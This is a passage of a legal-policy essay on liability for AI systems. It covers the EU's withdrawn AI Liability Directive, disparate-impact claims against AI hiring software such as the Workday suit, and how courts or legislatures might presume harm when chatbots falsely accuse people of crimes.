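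The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, and formally withdrew it that October. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), the Commission said that it foresaw no agreement and would consider a revised proposal or a different approach. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that one of the Parliament's committees called the directive premature and unnecessary, and IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* notes that the technology industry had been pressing for simpler rules.

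Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also justified the withdrawal by arguing that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). In 2022 the Commission had recommended the directive as a way to reduce fragmentation, since companies otherwise faced 27 different liability regimes. Her argument has some basis, because the proposal let each country keep rules that were more generous to claimants, but withdrawing it leaves the 27 regimes in place. Frattone concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses, because companies would have needed advice on each country's law in any case.

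### A hundred rejections

Leon, a Black accountant, applies for 100 jobs through the same screening software and is rejected every time. He may have been the weaker candidate each time. He can't see the other applications, the scores or the reasons for rejection, so he can't prove discrimination from his own file. European product liability law would not help him, because it excludes discrimination. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim that the directive would have simplified.

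American discrimination law has a method that doesn't depend on knowing why an employer rejected one particular person. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school diploma or a passing test score for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company could not show that they had anything to do with the work. The Court held them unlawful whatever the company had intended. Congress put the rule into statute in 1991, in three steps:

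1. The claimant shows that a particular hiring practice has a disproportionate effect on people of one race, sex, religion or national origin.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative was available and the employer refused to adopt it.

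Title VII normally requires the claimant to identify which part of the selection process caused the disparity. If the parts cannot be separated for analysis, the claimant may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception fits neural networks that screen applicants well, although Congress wrote it long before employers used them for that purpose.

Suppose the software assesses 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants with similar qualifications, and passes 200 of the white applicants (20%) and 100 of the Black applicants (10%) to a recruiter. Guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of a disproportionate effect. The Black applicants' rate is half the white applicants' rate, so the employer would have to justify the software.

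The figures do not show who lost a place. If the 300 places had gone equally to both groups, 50 more Black applicants would have reached the recruiter. Leon is one of 900 rejected Black applicants, so the chance that he is one of the 50 is about 6%.

The Supreme Court dealt with that step in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a case about a trucking company that had kept Black and Hispanic workers out of its best driving jobs. Once the government had proved a general practice of discrimination, the company had to show that it had rejected each applicant for a lawful reason. That case concerned deliberate discrimination, but a company that uses software to sort applicants has the same advantage in evidence. Where more applicants qualify for compensation than there were jobs, American courts have sometimes divided the lost wages among them, whereas in Amy's case one victim's loss was divided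 among many offenders.

The leading test of these rules is a suit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). One rejection arrived before two in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

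Suing the software company instead of 100 employers gives him a much better chance of finding a pattern, since one employer's rejection of one man cannot show one. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated screening to Workday and made it their agent. In 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Age claims are easier to defend under the statute, because the defendant has to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

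In June 2026 the court refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The suit's claims include disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called this "odd" for a Californian company, because the argument seemed to expose Workday to the laws of every other state and country instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies. To shift the burden, Mobley's lawyers will have to show a disparity in the company's own data.

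### When a presumption comes close to strict liability

Developers object that they cannot rebut a presumption if nobody can explain why a neural network gave a particular answer, so they will lose whenever the presumption applies. The law firm Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* warned that the withdrawn proposal could tilt the balance firmly towards claimants. The Commission had some sympathy with this worry and declined to reverse the burden of proof altogether, partly because it feared that greater liability would discourage companies from developing and using AI.

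Strict liability alone makes a company pay without fault, but only for damage it caused. If the law also presumes causation, the company may pay for damage it did not cause, so in one respect the objection understates the problem. Suppose 100 diabetics with the same pump end up in hospital, and the pump is responsible for 40 of the cases, but nobody can tell which. If courts accept a 40% chance as "likely", the manufacturer pays all 100 patients, including the 60 it did not injure. If they insist on more than 50%, it pays nobody, including the 40 it injured. Paying each patient 40% of their loss would make the total right, as Kennedy's shares were supposed to, but the directive has no such rule.

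A developer can often rebut a presumption without explaining its model. Workday could run thousands of old applications through its software again, changing only the details that reveal a person's race or age, and see whether the scores changed. This would be laborious but possible, since those details include graduation dates and club names as well as birthdays. A chatbot company could check whether anyone had asked its chatbot about Ana in the month before her dismissal. A company that kept no logs and ran no tests would struggle to rebut the presumption, but it chose not to collect this evidence, while Leon and Ana never had the chance to.

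Before the burden of proof shifts, Leon must show a disparity, and Erik must show a likely defect or a likely causal link. An unexplained bad result after using an AI system is not enough for either of them.

The reply works less well for a small company that builds a product on someone else's model. The company may be unable to rerun the model or see its logs, and the directive requires it to disclose only the evidence it has. As the manufacturer of the finished product, it still owes Erik the full amount. It can then try to recover the money from the model's developer, unless the developer was also a small firm and the company waived that right in their contract.

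## Rules that would keep a presumption within bounds

Developers have a similar complaint about presumed harm. Every language model makes some false statements about people, so if each one entitles somebody to compensation, a company might keep paying claims indefinitely. Eugene Volokh described this concern in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, part of a draft article he serialised on his blog in 2023. A company has to pay lawyers to defend weak claims as well as strong ones, and a jury may wrongly decide that a better design was possible. Insurers might refuse to cover the risk. OpenAI could absorb it, but a new competitor might not be able to. Volokh also compared chatbots with newspaper reporters, who know whether they are writing about a senator or a school bookkeeper and can take more risks with the senator. If a chatbot can't reliably tell them apart,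 its developer may make it vague about both.

Volokh took these worries seriously but noted that courts have let people sue the makers of other new products despite them. His count of cases for Reason had reached only nine by June 2026. That is weak reassurance, because a presumption of harm would give more people a reason to sue.

### Opening the logs

The mildest limit is to let the company rebut the presumption with its records. The logs might show that only Ana received the false answer, which would end her claim. They may also contain some evidence that a user believed it, such as a follow-up message asking for help with a letter turning Ana down.

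The same records would help Ana. In *Possible Damages in Lawsuits Against AI Companies for Defamatory Communications*, Volokh pointed out that a claimant could demand them through the court, since both OpenAI and Google keep users' histories. Lidsky and Daves (2025), in *Inevitable Errors*, would require developers to warn users about hallucinations and to keep search records for a limited time so that victims can prove damage to their reputations. In return, the law would treat developers as distributors, like bookshops, which are normally liable only if they knew or had reason to know that what they sold was defamatory.

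Better records would reduce mistakes under either rule. In the earlier illustration, where about half of the accusations did harm, requiring proof and presuming harm each led to 37 mistakes in every 100 cases. If the logs let 60% of victims prove their harm and let companies disprove harm for 60% of the unharmed claimants, each rule would lead to about 20.

Ana might not learn of the accusation until the company had deleted the logs. A court could presume that somebody else received the answer if the company had deleted the logs before the end of a required period, but not if the company had kept them that long. A long period would be worse for everyone else's privacy, since people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves. The company could limit the harm by keeping only the answers that link a named person to a crime.

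### Presuming harm only after a complaint

Volokh (2023), in *Large Libel Models?*, proposed a rule he calls notice and blocking. The article grew out of the case of a man he calls R.R., about whom a chatbot had invented a federal prosecution, with fake quotations attributed to real publications. Volokh's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* describes how the rule would work. R.R. tells the company, which can check a news archive and find that the quotations don't exist. The company adds the false claim to a table, and a filter then compares each new answer with the table before the user sees it, without changing the model. If the company does nothing and the chatbot repeats the claim, the company is publishing something it knows is false.

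Volokh's rule is about fault, but it also affects damages, because a company that knowingly repeats a falsehood meets *Gertz*'s condition for presumed harm. A presumption limited to repetition after a complaint is therefore the version the First Amendment most clearly allows. It would cover Ana even if a court considered embezzlement from a school a matter of public concern.

The company must actually have known, which is why Starbuck and Keene are arguing about who read their complaints. Volokh says a company can't protect itself by ignoring its mail. He cites a U.S. Supreme Court case in which a newspaper was given tapes that might have cleared the man it was about to accuse, but nobody there listened to them. The Court treated purposeful avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice.

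Ana would lose a great deal under the rule, because twelve people read the accusation before she knew about it and the presumption would cover only the thirteenth reader. That reader is no more likely to believe the chatbot than the first was, so a complaint doesn't make harm more probable. A complaint still makes a mistaken payment easier to justify, because the company could have avoided the payment by acting on it.

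Others would require both a complaint and proof of harm. Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, writing in the James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025), thinks that Section 230 should usually protect chatbot companies. He suggests an exception if the claimant meets five conditions:

- The model invented the accusation instead of repeating somebody else's.
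- The user did not ask for it or suggest it.
- The claimant gave the company the exact prompt and output, and explained why the output was false.
- The claimant suffered a concrete injury.
- The company failed to act within a reasonable time.

Ana would fail the fourth condition and possibly the third, because she doesn't know what the twelve users typed. Purnell also argues that heavy liability makes little sense for a shrinking problem, since models are inventing fewer facts. But if false accusations are becoming rare, compensating their victims is also becoming cheaper.

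American states have long applied a notice rule to newspapers. In California, someone libelled by a daily or weekly news publication can recover only special damages unless she demands a correction within 20 days of learning of the libel and the publisher fails to print one within three weeks. In 1993 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, approved a statute that extends the idea beyond the press. Under it, a claimant can recover only provable economic loss if the defendant publishes an adequate correction within 45 days of a request. A few states have adopted versions of it.

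These retraction laws take away the presumption in exchange for a correction, so they would leave Ana, who has lost no money, with no damages. But the model statute requires the correction to be reasonably likely to reach substantially the same audience as the accusation. A company would therefore have to tell the twelve users, because changing its future answers would not meet that condition.

Any complaint system also invites false complaints. Henderson and colleagues point out that people have abused the equivalent procedure in copyright law, and that some have invented lawsuits and judgments to get true information about themselves removed. Volokh would not make companies investigate real disputes, such as a credible newspaper report that its subject denies. An invented conviction is easier to check, because the company only has to find out whether a court record exists. The law could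 reasonably require Ana to say which court the chatbot named.

### Whether a model can be corrected

Notice is useful only if the company can do something about the complaint. When noyb complained in 2024 that ChatGPT had given someone the wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate whom ChatGPT had described as dead, found that it stopped answering questions about him after he complained. Binns and Edwards describe these filters as unreliable because they let some versions of a false claim through and also block true answers. If Ana shares her name with a woman convicted of embezzlement, a crude filter would hide that conviction too.

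Engineers can also change the model by retraining it without the offending documents, which is expensive, or by using cheaper methods that try to remove a document's influence afterwards. Binns and Edwards reviewed tests in which such removal damaged the model's other abilities, and they expect serious losses if removal requests run into the hundreds of thousands. Google received about three million requests to remove search results about people in the first five years of Europe's right to be forgotten. A third method edits the weights, the numbers inside the model, that produce a false statement. According to *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026), existing editing methods are effective at changing specific facts but fall short at erasing everything about one person.

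Ana needs only the easier kind of correction, since she wants the chatbot to stop mentioning one conviction. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) tested a system that keeps corrections in an outside table, which can override the output as the model writes. That is close to what Volokh imagined. An operator can delete an entry completely, whereas nobody can yet guarantee that a change to a model's weights has been fully undone. But anyone who breaks into the table could plant false statements about people.

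The technology therefore supports a duty to take reasonable steps, but not a guarantee that the accusation will never return. Volokh proposes that standard, and under it a company that took reasonable steps would not be liable for knowing falsehood. If a company blocks "Ana was convicted of embezzlement" and a month later its chatbot tells someone that she "took money from the school", the presumption would not apply as long as the filter was reasonable. Volokh thinks the remaining risk is modest, since most people who ask about R.R. want accurate information and won't try to get around a filter.

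### How many readers, and how serious

A legislature could also limit the presumption to accusations that reached a minimum number of readers. Under the earlier formula, the chance that at least one reader believes an accusation passes the break-even point of 53% with 4 readers if each has a 20% chance of believing it, 15 readers if the chance is 5%, and 38 if it is 2%. Ana's case, with twelve readers, would qualify only under the first assumption. Nobody knows which assumption is right, so any minimum in a statute would be partly a guess.

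Requiring a minimum audience would also exclude some of the strongest claims. Ben, the nurse whom a chatbot called bankrupt, had only one reader, but that reader was deciding whether to rent him a flat. Companies could not easily tell from a log whether a reader was a landlord or merely curious, although the reader's question sometimes makes this clear.

The gravity of a statement is easier to judge. The law could presume harm only from false statements that a named person committed a crime or comparable misconduct. This limit resembles the old categories of slander, and it suits AI cases because a company can search its output for accusations of crime and check many of them against public records. Ana would qualify without anyone having to count readers. Ben and Martin Kelly, the priest with an invented family, would have to prove harm, which may be possible for Ben if the landlord admits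 why he refused him. England's serious-harm test considers gravity and audience together, which is fairer but gives neither side much certainty until a judge rules.

### A modest sum, with more on proof

For sexual images, legislators have used both caps, such as Australia's ceiling on privacy awards, and fixed sums, such as the $150,000 in American law. For a false accusation, the earlier assumptions give some idea of a suitable amount. If each reader has a 2% chance of causing Ana to lose a job worth $40,000 a year, twelve readers create about a 22% chance, and her expected loss is about $8,600. With one reader, it is $800. An award of $150,000 would be far out of proportion to either loss.

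The fixed sum should count towards any loss that Ana later proves, so that she isn't paid twice. Each company should also pay it only once for each person accused. A chatbot may word the same accusation in twelve different ways, and a statute that treated each answer as a new violation would repeat the mistake Illinois made when its law counted every fingerprint scan separately.

The main drawback for victims is that $8,600 is too little to pay for a lawsuit against a technology company. Ana would need the right to recover her legal fees, or access to a cheap tribunal like British Columbia's. If her losses were large but she couldn't prove them, she would also get only the $8,600.

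### A correction instead of money

Some victims would be satisfied with a correction. In 1985 Representative Charles Schumer introduced a bill that would have let public figures sue for a declaration that a story was false. They would not have had to prove actual malice, but they could not have recovered damages. Congress did not pass it. An English court that finds for a defamation claimant can order the defendant to publish a summary of the judgment. Binns and Edwards think someone in Binns's position would care more about removing the false statement from future answers than about a small award.

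A declaration would almost completely address the fear of unlimited liability, because the company would pay only its legal costs. It would also remove most of the reason to ask whether Ana was harmed. But the twelve users probably don't read court files, so the court would have to order the company to write to them about the declaration.

The company could send a correction to users with accounts without telling Ana who they were. A court order requiring this would help her more than a newspaper's retraction helps its victim, because the correction would go to exactly the people who had seen the accusation. Thorson's experiment suggests that it would not fully restore her reputation, and it might remind a user of something he had forgotten, so Ana should be able to refuse it. American courts would hesitate to issue such an order because they are reluctant to make publishers print anything.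 A legislature could avoid that problem by making the correction voluntary and reducing the award if the company sends one, as the retraction statutes do.

### Proposals that leave harm for the victim to prove

Another group of proposals would change the test of fault without shifting the burden of proving harm. Nina Brown (2023), in *Bots Behaving Badly*, suggests borrowing from product liability, so that courts would examine how a company made its product rather than its state of mind, as they do with publishers in defamation cases. Brown's examples of defective design, as given in Margot Kaminski's Jotwell review, include training a model on data full of falsehoods, favouring sensational answers over accurate ones, and failing to test the model.

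This would help Ana prove the developer's carelessness, though she would need an expert to explain a better design. It would not show that any of the twelve readers thought less of her. Kaminski also doubts that the approach would survive *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the U.S. Supreme Court required proof of the speaker's state of mind before the law punishes some kinds of speech. That doubt matters more for public figures than for Ana, because *Gertz* lets private people win by proving negligence.

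Product liability claims have made progress in lawsuits over a different harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide. *The Listener's First Amendment* reports that a federal court treated the app as a product and let her claims of defective design and inadequate warnings proceed. The case has since settled, so no higher court ruled on whether the app was a product. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* argues that calling the claim a design defect doesn't avoid the First Amendment, because the alleged harm came entirely from the chatbot's words. The same objection would apply to Ana's case, but with less force, since the law has always allowed some claims over false statements about private people.

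A duty of care reaches a similar result through ordinary negligence law. NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* describes two ways to prove carelessness, both suggested by a New York University law clinic in *Walters*. A claimant could show that a different design would have reduced hallucinations without spoiling the product, or that the company failed to monitor its output after release. The second argument would suit Ana, because a company can notice twelve similar accusations more easily than one.

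Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* proposes a simpler test, under which a company is liable for a chatbot's advice if a human who gave the same advice would be. For accusations, this test comes close to strict liability, because a human writer who invented a criminal conviction would almost always be at fault.

Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that no new law is needed, because existing defamation law already makes a company liable if a defective design produced the accusation or if the company kept publishing it after learning that it was false. He cites a 1983 Georgia case about a telephone directory that printed a car repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". He also warns that special rules for AI would mostly help large companies, which have the lawyers to influence and obey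 them. His argument is strongest on fault, because existing law is much less settled on harm. Ana's claim, for example, would probably succeed in Canada and fail in Kansas.

Henderson and colleagues think it pointless to look for a chatbot's state of mind. They would make a company liable only if it had not followed standard practices for reducing false statements, which would give companies that follow them a safe harbour, or protection from liability. These practices might include correcting persistent errors after a complaint and not relying on a model's output alone in a search engine. They worry that without this protection, a company may deliberately avoid learning about its chatbot's errors, because knowing about them increases its liability.

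Deciding what counts as good practice is difficult. *Apertus 1.5* describes a defamation test of the sort a safe harbour should reward, but its developers released the model partly because it did better than other commonly used open models. If doing better than competitors is enough, the industry sets its own standard, as Goldman feared after *Walters*. Under a complete safe harbour, Ana would get nothing from a careful company, even if she could prove that she lost a job because of its chatbot.

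Federal bills have proposed both supporting and limiting lawsuits against AI companies. The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act of 2023, which would have confirmed that AI companies can be sued over their output, lapsed when that Congress ended. In 2025, the AI LEAD Act in the Senate proposed treating AI systems as products, while the RISE Act, also in the Senate, proposed immunity for developers when professionals such as doctors use their tools. Neither had reached a floor vote by the end of 2025. The RISE Act's immunity would not affect Ana because the people asking about her were not using the chatbot to serve clients.

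### A presumption with limits

Some of these devices work better together. A statute could presume harm when a chatbot falsely accuses a named private person of a crime and at least one other person receives the answer. The company could use its logs to rebut the presumption, but would lose the right to rebut it if it had deleted them too soon. If it failed to rebut the presumption, it would owe one fixed sum, perhaps $5,000, and more if the victim proved a larger loss. A safe harbour would excuse a careful company from the fixed sum until somebody complained, but not from any loss that its fault had caused and the victim could prove.

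If Ana's developer had followed good practice, she would get no automatic damages for the first twelve readers, but she could demand that the developer correct the answer and write to those readers. If it ignored her and a thirteenth person received the accusation, she would collect $5,000 unless the developer showed that this reader had not believed the accusation. If the developer had been careless from the start, she could claim the $5,000 at once.

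These rules would limit the company's total liability. Suppose the chatbot accuses 10,000 people and 500 of them find out. If the company was careless, it would owe them at most $2.5 million in fixed sums, compared with $25 million if each won $50,000, the amount the juries awarded in *Gertz* and *Greenmoss*. If it was careful and only ten accusations recurred after complaints, it would owe $50,000.

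The part of the rule that applies before a complaint is the most open to constitutional challenge, because a fixed sum for unproved harm to reputation would probably count as presumed damages. If a court decided that the theft of school money was a public matter, Ana could claim the $5,000 only by proving actual malice.
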